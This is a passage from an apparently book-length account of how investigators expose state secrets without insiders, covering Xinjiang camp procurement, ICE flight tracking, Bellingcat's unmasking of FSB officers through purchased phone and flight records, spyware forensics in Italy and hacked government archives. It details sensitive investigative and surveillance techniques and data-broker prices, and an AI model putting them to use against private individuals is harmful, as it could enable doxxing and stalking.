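By that May, the German scholar Adrian Zenz had collected 73 of these procurement and construction notices in *New Evidence for China's Political Re-education Campaign in Xinjiang*. They were worth about 680 million yuan, or a little over $100 million, and almost all dated from after March 2017. The work and equipment requested included perimeter walls, barbed wire, reinforced doors, surveillance systems, watchtowers and guard rooms for armed police. The news agency Agence France-Presse later found that the department in charge of the centres in Hotan, in southern Xinjiang, had ordered 2,768 police batons and 1,367 pairs of handcuffs for these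 supposed vocational schools.

The notices helped distinguish camps from ordinary prisons, which satellite images alone couldn't do, because a notice often named the kind of institution it was for. It also gave a location. Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, searched satellite images of places named in the notices and confirmed that the compounds had been built. A notice alone showed only that officials planned to build, and they can cancel or change a project after advertising for bids.

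No official had to leak the notices, and they were easy to authenticate because the government had published them itself. Local officials presumably published them because they couldn't hire a builder without saying what they wanted built. The notices couldn't show who was inside, or on what grounds.

### Following deportation flights

The US government openly deports people, so Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) flights, unlike renditions, are not secret, but it is much less open about where each plane goes and whom it carries. Tom Cartwright, a former JPMorgan executive, began tracking the flights in 2020. By August 2025, when the advocacy group Human Rights First took over the project, he had logged more than 40,000, according to the group's *ICE Flight Monitor*. The group's *ICE Flight Monitor October 2026 Report* (2026) puts the total since 2020 at more than 68,000.

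ICE flights were easy to identify at first. According to ProPublica, a human rights centre in Washington state noticed that their call signs began with "RPN-", for "repatriate". Anyone could enter the prefix on a free tracking website to find a plane's tail number, then use that number to find its owner. After the centre published this in 2019, ICE switched to its charter companies' call signs, and people tracking its flights had to distinguish them from the companies' other flights. Human Rights First now checks flight data against public records, press reports, and accounts from lawyers, families and observers. In its *ICE Flight Monitor Interactive Dashboard*, the group warns that it may correct entries later. Some carriers also legally block their tail numbers from public tracking websites.

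The data are good for counting flights and finding where they go. In September 2026, 116 removal flights went to Mexico, 35% of that month's total, according to Human Rights First's *ICE Flight Monitor’s September Report Reveals Alarming Increases*. Counting passengers requires an observer at the airport. Nick Benson, who watches the planes at Minneapolis–St. Paul airport, estimated that 2,339 people left Minnesota this way in January 2026. Savi Arvey, who runs the monitoring project, told WYSU (2026) that her team could not track that number.

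Individual passengers are even harder to trace, and the names on one charter airline's manifests came out only after hackers broke in. After the *New York Times* reported that the government had mistakenly deported Alejandro Juarez to Mexico while he was waiting for a court hearing, the ICE Flight Monitor (2025) responded in October 2025. The project had tracked a flight from Newark to Harlingen, Texas, on 20 September, and believed that Juarez had been on it. The flight data supplied a likely plane and route, but nobody could have learned from them that he had a hearing pending.

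The time of a flight can be evidence. On the evening of 15 March 2025 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the government not to remove Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, and told its lawyers to turn back any planes already in the air. Public tracking data showed that two planes had left by then and that a third took off from Texas a few minutes after the written order. Government lawyers answered that the people on the third plane were leaving under other laws. The tracking data couldn't show whether that was true.

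### The men who followed Navalny

On 20 August 2020, Alexey Navalny, Russia's leading opposition politician, collapsed on a flight from Tomsk, Siberia, to Moscow. A German military laboratory and the international chemical weapons inspectorate found a Soviet-developed nerve agent of the Novichok group. On 14 December, Bellingcat and the Russian outlet The Insider, working with Der Spiegel and CNN, named officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had been following him.

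The investigators started from phone numbers Bellingcat already had from investigating SC Signal, a Moscow institute that officially developed sports drinks but that Bellingcat had linked to nerve agent research. Bellingcat had call records for two of the institute's executives, which showed the times of calls and the numbers involved but not what anyone said. Its researchers expected a burst of calls with the GRU, the Russian military intelligence agency they blamed for the 2018 poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) reports that they found no such burst, and that the institute had instead been talking to the FSB, most of all on 6 July.

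The researchers matched phone numbers to names using GetContact, an app that pools its users' address books. Someone had saved one caller's number as "Alexey Podlipki FSB". Nothing was known to have happened to Navalny on 6 July, so in November Christo Grozev, Bellingcat's lead Russia investigator, asked him about that date. Navalny replied that his wife Yulia had suddenly fallen ill that day while on holiday in Kaliningrad. In *'It's always a choice'*, an interview for the Russian outlet Meduza, Grozev said this was when he first thought they had found something (Yapparova, 2020).

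The researchers also searched passenger lists. They guessed that anyone shadowing Navalny would avoid his flights, so they looked for people who had flown to Novosibirsk on the same day as him or the day before, and who also had tickets from Tomsk to Moscow for 20 or 21 August. They found an Alexey Frolov, who had booked his return together with an Ivan Spiridonov and a Vladimir Panyaev. Frolov and Spiridonov had no taxpayer number, no car and no registered address. Panyaev was using his real name, and someone had saved his phone number with "FSB" in front of it.

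Records of Panyaev's older trips led to a colleague named Alexey Alexandrov, whose date of birth was exactly one year from Frolov's and whose wife's maiden name was Frolova. The FSB made up cover identities by keeping the officer's first name, shifting the date of birth slightly and often using the maiden name of a wife or girlfriend as the surname.

| Officer | Born | Cover surname | Cover date of birth |
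|---|---|---|---|
| Alexey Alexandrov | 16 June 1981 | Frolov | 16 June 1980 |
| Ivan Osipov | 21 August 1976 | Spiridonov | 21 August 1975 |
| Konstantin Kudryavtsev | 28 April 1980 | Sokolov | 28 April 1979 |
| Oleg Tayakin | 6 December 1980 | Tarasov | 6 June 1980 |

Alexandrov's phone provided the decisive evidence, since a similar birthday is only a hint. He had booked no travel under his own name, but he twice switched on his regular phone during the trip. On 14 August it connected to a mast in Novosibirsk near Navalny's hotel. At 12.48 a.m. on 20 August it exchanged a single byte of data with the network in central Tomsk, just north of the hotel where Navalny was asleep.

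Car records helped identify other colleagues. Mikhail Shvets, whom Alexandrov had phoned, had registered his car at an FSB special operations centre, as had about 190 other people. Stanislav Makshakov's phone number had been used to pay for hundreds of parking sessions in Moscow. The car's registration listed his address as a military scientific centre, and the call records suggested that he was supervising the team.

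Bellingcat's *FSB Team of Chemical Weapon Experts Implicated in Alexey Navalny Novichok Poisoning* (2020) counts 37 trips by the team to places that Navalny visited between 2017 and 2020. The most telling trip may be one that two of the officers made to Astrakhan in April 2017, the team's only group journey that year that didn't coincide with one of Navalny's. Navalny had bought a ticket to Astrakhan, and stayed at home only because an attacker had thrown a corrosive dye in his face the day before. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for two FSB officers to make the same trip he had planned.

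Grozev still worried about false data. He told Yapparova that one dealer had sold him a flight manifest with 177 names when another copy had 179, and the two missing passengers "were the most interesting". So he bought ten sets of phone records from ten different dealers without telling them what he was looking for. Bellingcat also kept dozens of databases that had leaked years earlier, which the FSB could no longer alter. If an officer's date of birth in a new file differed from the one in a 2013 vehicle register, that suggested that the new file had been altered. The FSB once tried to protect its officers by making passport searches return other people's photographs, but Grozev noticed because searches for some of the men returned photographs of women.

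The records showed that men with medical and chemical weapons training had followed Navalny for years, some under false names, and that one of them was close to his hotel around the time of the poisoning. They didn't show anyone applying the poison. Grozev admitted that the phone calls could have been about anything, and Bellingcat used the word "implicated" in its headline. The records also showed that Kudryavtsev, one of the officers, had flown to Omsk, where doctors had first treated Navalny, for less than ten hours on 25 August, but they didn't show why. Navalny phoned him, pretended to be a senior official's aide, and recorded him saying he had been sent to clean the poison off Navalny's clothes.

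### The data market and its clerks

Russians call the trade in personal records probiv. According to Bellingcat, the people who look up the records are often low-level employees of banks, phone companies and police departments, who sell them through anonymous dealers. Some searches are now automated. A service on the messaging app Telegram charged about €10 for the passport number, car and usual parking places of one of the GRU officers whom Bellingcat had identified in the Skripal case.

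Fresh phone records cost far more. A source in the market quoted Meduza up to 80,000 roubles ($1,090) for one number's call history, 25,000 ($340) for a location and about 10,000 ($135) for a passenger list. Meduza put the cost of an investigation like this one at up to a million roubles ($13,630), while Time (2021) reports that Grozev spent $30,000 of his own money. The $30,000 figure is believable because he bought records for another ten to fifteen phone accounts, which at the top price could have cost 1.2 million roubles, not counting passenger lists.

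This disclosure was not entirely without insiders. Public apps and old databases supplied many of the names, but someone with access to a phone company's systems probably had to look up the records that placed Alexandrov in Tomsk. Such a person need not be a government insider, although a police clerk certainly is. In *Bellingcat on Navalny* (Gunkel, 2020), Grozev said that the people who helped obtain the data took considerable risks.

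Even so, a bribed clerk contributes much less than a whistleblower, who knows why a record matters. The clerk only looks up a number the buyer has already chosen. Grozev had to work out which numbers to buy, and he had a lead only because Navalny had survived a poisoning that foreign laboratories could confirm. If the FSB had killed a less prominent man and a local doctor had written "heart failure" on the certificate, Grozev might never have known to ask. One advantage of using a clerk who doesn't know the story is that he can't slant the evidence to fit it.

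The clerk also hasn't agreed to the risk the way a whistleblower has. The Nation Thailand's *Bellingcat breaks stories that newsrooms envy* (2021) reports that a broker wrote Grozev an angry letter after an early story came out. The broker had taken him for "a regular, small-time criminal" like his other clients, and considered a journalist unacceptable. His objection was reasonable, because a jealous husband who buys his wife's phone records is unlikely to lead the FSB to the seller.

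### Whether journalists should buy

Grozev defends buying data by saying that he does so only when free data have run out and he strongly suspects the state of a crime. If a government is hiding its wrongdoing and purchased data are the only way to prove it, he considers the purchase justified. He also told Yapparova that political pressure made it impossible for any Russian investigator to do the job, and compared his work to an ambulance that is allowed to speed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Grozev gave himself the exemption that an ambulance gets from the law. But no police force in any country was investigating the poisoning, so he could not have left the work to anyone else.

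Most American newsrooms forbid paying for information, especially when it may be stolen. The usual reason is that payment encourages sources to invent things. That risk is lower with a dealer who doesn't know what the buyer hopes to find, but it remains because the dealer may be working for the FSB. Payment also supports a trade that serves fraudsters, blackmailers and suspicious spouses. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, told Time that the group had bought data only when investigating chemical weapons in Russia, because of the "extreme nature" of those weapons. Bellingcat doesn't buy data with its foundation grants, so Grozev used his own savings.

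A newsroom that follows a rule against buying records can still benefit when someone else buys them. CNN cited phone records and flight manifests "obtained by Bellingcat" without explaining how Bellingcat had obtained them. Alicia Shepard, a former ombudsman for the broadcaster NPR, thought that CNN should at least have linked to Bellingcat's account of its methods. CNN stood by its reporting. Edward Wasserman, who teaches media ethics at Berkeley, defended the purchase because he thought the crime far outweighed the officers' claim to privacy, but he would not defend buying records to expose salacious trivia.

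Bought data can also mislead an honest buyer. The Insider relied on a leaked database to report the daughter of a senior Russian official held French citizenship. She then produced a French residence permit, which suggested she might only have a home there. The Insider had to amend the story.

Bellingcat had identified fifteen members of the FSB unit but named only eight, the ones whose actions Grozev could find no innocent explanation for. His wife thought it was wrong to publish the private details of people who were following the state's orders. Grozev disagreed because he thought they had always had a choice.

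Several dealers stopped working with Bellingcat after the Navalny story appeared. Grozev said he would still try to make sure they were all right. He could hardly do the same for the clerks, since he presumably didn't know most of their names.

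## Forensic evidence from phones and software

Grozev depended on dealers and clerks for phone records. Evidence of government hacking can be easier to get, because some of it is on the victim's own phone, which the victim can take to a laboratory without any official's help. Outsiders can also examine the software that a government issues to its police if they can get a copy.

### How a laboratory examines a phone

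The spyware that governments buy can copy a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Operators often install it with a zero-click attack, which uses a flaw in the phone or an app and works without the owner opening anything. The owner usually notices nothing. But the phone logs which programs ran, which servers it contacted and which accounts sent it messages, and these logs can record some of the spyware's activity.

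Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's Security Lab do much of the public work on phone logs. Their analysts copy the logs and compare them with indicators, which are traces already tied to a particular spyware product, such as a program name or server address. Amnesty released a free tool for this comparison, the Mobile Verification Toolkit, in 2021. Analysts also look for entries that ordinary software shouldn't produce, so they can sometimes detect spyware that nobody has identified before.

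*Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (Biselli, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab and an Italian company, Forenser, each found signs of spyware from the summer of 2021 on the iPhone of Giorgia Linardi, Italian spokesperson for the sea rescue organisation Sea-Watch. In the phone's shutdown log, Forenser found programs disguised as parts of Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices. Citizen Lab couldn't identify the spyware, so Linardi knows that someone hacked her phone, but not with what product or for which government.

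In *Graphite Caught*, a June 2025 report, Citizen Lab calls a person "targeted" if a spyware operator selected them for infection. A warning from WhatsApp may be enough to establish this. Citizen Lab uses "infected" only when forensic evidence confirms that the attack succeeded.

### Paragon's spyware in Italy

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company whose founders include former prime minister Ehud Barak, sells spyware called Graphite. One of its executives said in 2021 that the company would never sell to non-democratic regimes. Citizen Lab's investigation of Graphite began with the company's servers.

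In 2024 a collaborator told Citizen Lab researchers about a domain name that led to a suspicious server. Web servers identify themselves with certificates, and this one's lacked some usual details and followed an odd naming scheme. The researchers searched Censys, a service that scans the internet and records what it finds, for certificates with the same oddities. They found 150, about half of them in use, mostly on rented cloud servers. Two of the server addresses had also presented a different kind of certificate, which led to a second group of servers, apparently on the premises of Paragon and its customers. Israeli addresses in that group had displayed a page titled "Paragon", and a related certificate from 2019 gave the organisation's name as "Graphite". *Virtue or Vice?* (2025), Citizen Lab's report, describes this as strong circumstantial evidence linking the servers to Paragon.

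The search also turned up likely customers. Each codename began with the first letter of the country where the server was, such as "astra" in Australia and "drt" in Denmark. The Canadian server's address was registered to "Integrated Communications", and another internet subscriber with that name had listed the Ontario Provincial Police headquarters as its address. Citizen Lab called the force only a potential customer. The search missed Italy, whose government later admitted being a customer.

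Citizen Lab gave its findings to Meta, WhatsApp's owner. WhatsApp then found and blocked a zero-click attack that it attributed to Paragon, and on 31 January 2025 it warned the holders of about 90 accounts. Three Italians who received the warning let Citizen Lab examine their Android phones: Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who founded Mediterranea Saving Humans, a group that rescues migrants at sea.

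The analysts searched the three phones for a log trace that they called BIGPRETZEL and believed only Graphite leaves. They found it on Caccia's and Casarini's phones but not on Cancellato's, and WhatsApp confirmed that it also associated the trace with Paragon. One phone had the trace on seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025, and the other on 23 December. (The March report assigns the seven dates to Caccia and the June report assigns them to Casarini, so one of them must be wrong.)

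Citizen Lab also examined the iPhones of three people Apple had warned. One of them, David Yambio, works closely with Casarini and Caccia and received his warning in November 2024. His phone showed an attempted infection from June 2024, and Apple confirmed the attack. Citizen Lab declined to attribute it to Paragon because the only link was his association with Casarini and Caccia.

The evidence from the other two iPhones was stronger. One belonged to a prominent European journalist who asked to stay anonymous. Its logs contained requests to a server that matched the search pattern at the time, and a message account that the researchers concluded had delivered the attack. The same account appeared in the logs of Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage's Naples newsroom. Citizen Lab attributed both cases to Graphite with "high confidence". Spyware companies normally give each customer its own infrastructure,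 so the researchers concluded that a single customer had targeted both journalists, but they couldn't tell which one.

Italian prosecutors later had their own experts examine some of the same phones, with partly different results.

| Person | Warning from | Citizen Lab, 2025 | Prosecutors' experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giuseppe Caccia | WhatsApp | Infected with Graphite | Spyware found |
| Luca Casarini | WhatsApp | Infected with Graphite | Spyware found |
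| Francesco Cancellato | WhatsApp | No trace found | Spyware found |
| Ciro Pellegrino | Apple | Targeted with Graphite | No trace found |
| Unnamed European journalist | Apple | Infected with Graphite | No result reported |
| David Yambio | Apple | Targeted with unidentified spyware | No result reported |

### What Italy admitted

On 6 February 2025 the Italian government denied any knowledge of the affair. Six days later a minister told parliament that the government was a Paragon customer, but denied that the intelligence services had spied on the known targets. A week after that, the government told parliament that anything it hadn't yet disclosed was classified. Paragon's chairman wrote to Citizen Lab that the summary he had received contained inaccuracies, but he then declined to specify any.

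COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, published its report that June. It acknowledged that the government had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia, the two men on whose phones Citizen Lab had found BIGPRETZEL. Outsiders could hardly hope for a better test of the method, because the committee could question the agencies and inspect their systems. According to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*, the committee concluded that the security services hadn't spied on Cancellato and suggested there was no evidence of Graphite on his phone. The committee did not investigate Pellegrino's case.

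Prosecutors in Rome and Naples appointed a panel of university specialists, and Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026) names seven people whose phones the panel examined. In March 2026 the prosecutors announced that the panel had found spyware on three phones, including Cancellato's, despite the committee's earlier doubts about it. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’* reports that all three attacks came in the early hours of 14 December 2024, so the prosecutors thought the attacks might belong to one campaign. That was eight days before the earliest trace Citizen Lab had found on any of these phones. Its researchers had warned that Android logs are patchy and that they might have missed earlier infections.

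Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) presents the finding by the prosecutors' experts as validation of the lab's forensic analysis. That is a little generous. In June 2025 the lab still had no forensic evidence from Cancellato's phone and was relying on WhatsApp's warning, which is what the experts really confirmed.

The experts also contradicted Citizen Lab on Pellegrino, finding nothing on his phone. "I'm pretty disconcerted," he told TechCrunch, and asked why Apple would have warned him if nothing had happened. The two findings may be compatible. Citizen Lab had found the attacker's account in his logs, which is evidence of an attempt. The experts may have been looking for the spyware itself, or may have examined the phone after the log entry was gone. Pellegrino hadn't seen their full report, so he couldn't check.

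### From the product to the agency

Evidence from a phone can identify the spyware but rarely who was using it. Paragon's customers have that information in their own records. According to TechCrunch's *Italian lawmakers say Italy used spyware to target phones of immigration activists*, COPASIR found that an operator has to log in to Graphite, Paragon's spyware, with a username and password. It also found that the customer's server keeps a detailed log of every use, and that the customer can't delete this log.

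Outsiders can't see these internal logs, but the prosecutors could. On the server of AISI, Italy's domestic intelligence agency, they found operations against Caccia and Casarini but none against Cancellato, TechCrunch reported. Italy's foreign intelligence agency had also used Graphite, according to Amnesty International's *Italy* (2025). A foreign customer could have been responsible for the attack on Cancellato, so the shared date doesn't show that an Italian agency carried out all three attacks. The Meloni government has denied any involvement in the attack on Cancellato, according to Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2026), in *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm*.

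Paragon might be able to settle the matter. Citizen Lab cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that the company offered to help investigate Cancellato's case and Italy refused. Italy's intelligence coordinators said that accepting would have exposed their activities to Paragon. *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that the company didn't answer requests that Italian magistrates later sent through Israel.

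Other countries' cases have stalled at the same point. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company behind the spyware Predator. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) describes this as the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe, but nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance. In Spain and Hungary the authorities have cited national security and told victims almost nothing. A spyware company's own files can provide the missing evidence. In 2015 a hacker released the files of the Italian company Hacking Team, which confirmed earlier suspicions about its customers.

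Identifying the agency behind an operation does not prove that it broke the law. COPASIR judged the surveillance of Casarini and Caccia lawful, and the two men dispute its reasons. A phone's logs cannot show whether surveillance was lawful, because that depends on who authorised it and on what grounds.

The cases that reach a laboratory are also unrepresentative. Someone has to suspect an attack, usually because a company has sent a warning, and then give a stranger a phone that holds private messages and, in a journalist's case, information about sources. Citizen Lab writes that most of its Italian cases would have stayed hidden without the warnings from WhatsApp and Apple. Sea-Watch had Linardi's phone examined only after other rescue groups had discovered spyware on theirs. The number of confirmed infections is therefore a minimum, and it is weak evidence of which groups a government spies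 on most.

A test that finds no spyware doesn't prove that a phone is free of it, as Cancellato's case showed. Graphite is especially hard to find because it loads itself into apps already on the phone, so there may be no unfamiliar program for an analyst to notice. The researchers point out that this method also has a drawback for Paragon, because the companies that make those apps collect crash reports and other diagnostic data and may detect the spyware when an analyst holding the phone can't. If more spyware works this way, outside investigators will depend more on a few large technology companies, which can decide for themselves whom to warn.

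### The police app from Xinjiang

Investigators can sometimes examine the government's software. *Spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) describes FirmaDigitale, a fake Italian Interior Ministry app that promised asylum seekers news of their applications but allowed someone to intercept their conversations. A company that supplies the Italian police developed the app, but that doesn't by itself show that the police ordered it.

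The best-known analysis of this kind concerns an app that connected officials and police officers in Xinjiang to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that collects data on the region's residents and flags people it rates as suspicious. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018. Its report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, doesn't disclose where the copy came from, so an insider may have supplied it.

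The organisation hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer the app. The analysts had no username or password, so they couldn't log in, and they didn't connect to the police servers. They rebuilt as many of the app's screens as they could and read the source code for the rest.

Several pieces of evidence suggested that the app was genuine. Its developer belonged at the time to a state-owned military contractor, and a subsidiary of that contractor supplied the IJOP, according to procurement notices. Official media had described officers using such an app, and a person who knew the app recognised the screenshots. Former residents had also described police asking questions that matched the app's forms, such as how long someone had owned a phone number.

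Most of the rules were simple. The system could send an officer to investigate if the person buying petrol wasn't the car's registered owner, or if a household used an "unusual" amount of electricity. In the electricity cases, the officer chose an explanation from a menu that included renovation, new appliances, farming and "no explanation". Other triggers included a phone or identity card that the system had lost track of, a long stay abroad, and being related to someone who had a new phone number. Officers had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention, and treated avoiding the front door or donating to a mosque as suspicious.

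Very little of the behaviour that the app flagged is a crime in China, and this is the strongest evidence against the government. The app sent officers to investigate people who had borrowed a car, although the government said that its systems targeted terrorists with precision. Two of the app's menus are almost as damaging. One listed "political education" separately from criminal detention as a reason why an identity card might no longer show up, and another included political education camps among the places where officers collected data. This version of the app dates from November 2017, nine months before China denied to the United Nations that such camps existed.

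Outsiders could read these rules because thousands of officials needed the questions and menus on their phones to act on them. The central system that flagged people stayed on police servers, and Human Rights Watch called it "largely a black box". The app doesn't show how much electricity use counted as unusual or how the system weighted different signs.

An app may also contain code that never runs. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used facial recognition from the Chinese company Face++ to check people's identity cards. The company objected that the account in the code had never been active. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code didn't work and published a correction, though the app had other facial recognition functions.

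The copy contained no records of real people. The two sample cases in the code were invented, including one about a "Zhang San", roughly the Chinese John Doe. Human Rights Watch could therefore list the grounds for suspicion and see that officers might have to question or immediately arrest someone a checkpoint had picked out, but it couldn't count how many people the system had flagged or how many of them the police had detained. It also had no order from a senior official approving the rules. It relied on interviews for evidence of the consequences, including one with a woman whose husband had travelled back to Xinjiang. Officials found WhatsApp on his phone and asked for the receipt, which she sent. Shortly afterwards they took him to a political education camp.

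## Hacked archives and the people who release them

Government servers hold material that the Xinjiang police app lacked, such as senior officials' orders and records of real people, and hackers sometimes copy it. A hacked archive is the closest an outsider can get to the documents an insider might leak, but it comes without an insider to explain them.

### What counts as a public interest hack

Coleman defines a public interest hack as an advertised break-in to release documents of political consequence. An ordinary leak doesn't qualify because an insider already has access. A criminal breach usually has another purpose, such as ransom or the sale of card numbers, and sabotage and website defacement yield no documents. Coleman also excludes a mid-1990s hack of the Church of Scientology, because the hacker posted the files without revealing how he or she had got them. "Public interest" here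 means that both the hack and the documents attract the public's interest, whether or not the release does the public any good.

Hackers had the means to steal and release archives in the 1990s, but Coleman suggested that the tactic barely existed before 2007. The experts she consulted didn't believe her, though none could name an earlier case that fitted.

In her account, activists began releasing hacked material partly by accident. In 2007 hackers took emails that suggested a white supremacist radio host was an FBI informer. The next year David Kernell broke into the email account of Sarah Palin, then running for vice-president, and complained that he had found "nothing incriminating". In 2010 Anonymous, a loose network of online activists, knocked a British law firm's website offline, and the firm accidentally exposed its own email while restoring the site. The press took a keen interest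 in the emails, and Anonymous began deliberately looking for such material.

Early in 2011, hackers from Anonymous searched the Tunisian prime minister's servers and found nothing useful. Two weeks later they took the emails of HBGary Federal, a security contractor whose chief executive was trying to identify them, and found a plan to discredit WikiLeaks and a journalist who supported it. The chief executive resigned. Later that year hackers took the emails of Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, this time not in retaliation. Coleman thinks the tactic had by then become a pattern that others could copy.

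She divides the hackers into two kinds. Hacktivists state their aims, as Phineas Fisher did after taking the emails of the spyware company Hacking Team. A year later the company lost its licence to export outside the European Union. Other groups advertise the hack but hide their purpose. The first of these was Guardians of Peace, which released Sony Pictures' emails in 2014. The US government blamed North Korea, though some security experts found the evidence thin.

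The hackers who took the Democratic National Committee's emails in 2016 were working for a state, and they also hid their purpose. On 14 June the security company CrowdStrike attributed the break-in to Russian intelligence. The next day someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have done it as an independent hacktivist. The journalist Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai told Coleman that the character looked hastily invented, since a hacker who wanted credit would be unlikely to borrow another hacker's name. A related website, DCLeaks, had begun publishing on 8 June, so the Russians may have planned a release before anyone accused them. In 2018 American prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers.

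Coleman still counts this as a public interest hack, and it fits her definition. A state's hack-and-leak operation can look exactly like a hacktivist's, including the manifesto. The difference is who gave the order, which readers can't learn from the documents.

### The Mexican army's email

Hacked archives can threaten a government quickly. Coleman writes that in Peru in 2014, emails taken from officials by a two-person crew contained so much evidence of corruption that they led to a vote that fell just one short of forcing a change of leadership. The Mexican army's emails took longer to have an effect but proved more about a single secret.

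In September 2022 a hacktivist group called Guacamaya offered journalists and human rights organisations six terabytes of the defence ministry's email. President López Obrador confirmed the theft, DW reported, but said that the hackers had taken nothing sensitive. (The files included details of his heart condition.)

R3D, a Mexican digital rights group, was then about a week from publishing an investigation with Citizen Lab. The two groups had found Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on the phones of at least two journalists and a human rights defender. They suspected the army but had only circumstantial evidence. In The Record's *Internal documents show Mexican army used spyware against civilians* (2023), R3D's director, Luis Fernando García, calls the hacked emails "the missing key". They included a letter to the head of the army about a contract of around 140 million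 pesos with the company that had the exclusive right to sell Pegasus licences in Mexico. The army had told R3D that no such contract existed. García had little doubt that the emails were authentic, partly because R3D had requested one of them under freedom of information law and received the same text.

The most damaging document was a briefing sheet describing private conversations that Raymundo Ramos, who was investigating killings by soldiers in the border town of Nuevo Laredo, had with journalists between 16 and 26 August 2020. Citizen Lab had independently found that someone targeted his phone with Pegasus in the same period. According to ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, the sheet came from a military intelligence centre that the public had never heard of. In an internal analysis, the centre had listed public knowledge of its activities among its main threats.

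The archive identified the customer, the unit and several of the officers involved, whereas phone forensics in the Italian cases identified the product but not always the customer. This also made the legal question much easier, because Mexico's armed forces are not allowed to intercept civilians' communications at all, and the federal judiciary had no record of authorising anyone to spy on Ramos.

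Federal authorities opened an investigation, according to The Guardian's *México investigará presuntos abusos contra los derechos humanos cometidos por militares* (2023). López Obrador maintained that the army did intelligence work but didn't spy on anyone. García later told Aristegui (2024), in *Entrevista / Luis Fernando García*, that the federal audit office had confirmed the contracts in response to R3D's requests. So R3D learned from the hacked files what to ask for, and the audit office then supplied evidence that didn't come from the hack.

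Finding such documents takes a long time. The hacked archive holds an estimated four million emails and records, and *Mexican Military Surveilled Ayotzinapa Student Teachers for Years Before 43 Disappeared*, by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, draws on just 20 of them. It uses them to show that the army had watched students at a rural teachers' college for years before 43 of them disappeared in 2014, and that the defence secretary had overseen a campaign to discredit their parents. García said that a keyword search wasn't enough, and that researchers had to combine the files with their own investigations.

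An insider may have helped Guacamaya. In March 2023 the army detained a lieutenant colonel from the ministry's computing department over the hack. A military judge soon granted him provisional release, according to Infobae's *Liberaron a mando militar detenido por hackeo de Guacamaya Leaks* (2023). The ministry also tightened its checks on computer staff to prevent leaks, according to Mexico News Daily's *Army officer detained in connection with Defense Ministry hack*. None of this establishes that anyone helped the hackers, since an army may also punish an officer for failing to keep them out.

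### Belarusian police files

After the disputed presidential election of August 2020, police in Belarus beat and detained large numbers of protesters. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, hackers who openly want to overthrow President Lukashenko, released parts of a huge collection of police data. The Independent reported that the data included video from detention centres, personal details of spies and top officials, names of alleged informers and secret recordings of phone calls.

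The most revealing files were recordings the interior ministry had made by bugging its own employees. The hackers said they had 5.3 million of them, according to the opposition news site Charter 97. In some, security officials appeared to order subordinates to beat and terrify peaceful protesters. A commander who gives such an order by phone probably does so to avoid leaving a written record, but the ministry distrusted its own officers and had recorded their calls.

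The hackers also copied the national passport database. According to CEPA, a think tank, Belarusian journalists used it to show that the authorities had failed to report more than 32,000 deaths during the Covid pandemic. A passport database presumably records deaths from every cause, so the figure depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the pandemic.

The earlier releases helped to justify international sanctions, according to The Daily Swig's *‘Belarus Cyber-Partisans’ say they gained access to all entries in and out*. *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher, 2023) describes how ByPol, a group of former Belarusian security officers, helped the hackers analyse and authenticate the files. ByPol's members hadn't supplied the data, but they knew how the police worked because they had been insiders.

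More troublingly, ByPol also used the data to build a facial recognition system from ten million passport and driving licence photographs, more than the population of Belarus. It uses the system to identify police officers filmed attacking protesters, and also suspected spies. A mistaken match could put an innocent person in danger, and none of the people in the photographs agreed to this use of them.

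The Cyber Partisans also claim acts of sabotage, which fall outside Coleman's definition. In November 2026 they and another group, Silent Crow, said they had spent months inside Russia's statistics agency, taken its documents and then wiped its servers. *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the agency admitted the attack but found no evidence of a data leak. Russia's Supreme Court had banned both groups as extremist in July, according to Kommersant's *«Киберпартизан» осудили и по-русски, и по-белорусски* (2026).

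### Government data on contractors' servers

Hackers can sometimes expose what a government does by breaking into a company that works for it. In May 2025 people using the name Anonymous broke into GlobalX, a charter airline that carries deportees for ICE. They defaced its website with a message about the government's defiance of a judge, and gave reporters passenger manifests for flights between 19 January and 1 May. Flight trackers had already shown when the three planes of 15 March left for El Salvador, but not who was on them. The news site 404 Media found dozens of people on the manifests who weren't on a government list of deportees published earlier by CBS News. A manifest shows whom the airline expected to carry, so it doesn't prove that each of them boarded, but lawyers and relatives now had names to ask the government about.

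The same month, a hacker took 410 gigabytes of data from TeleMessage, which supplied officials with a modified version of the messaging app Signal that kept copies of their messages. A Reuters photographer had just caught Mike Waltz, then national security adviser, using it in a cabinet meeting. Reuters identified more than 60 government users in the data, including diplomats, Secret Service members and at least one White House employee, though the messages were fragments from roughly a single day. TeleMessage had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should have prevented it from reading the messages, but its server held readable copies. The company suspended the service. The data was evidence of carelessness with official secrets rather than of a crime. Despite its size, it was far less informative than a few emails from Mexico.

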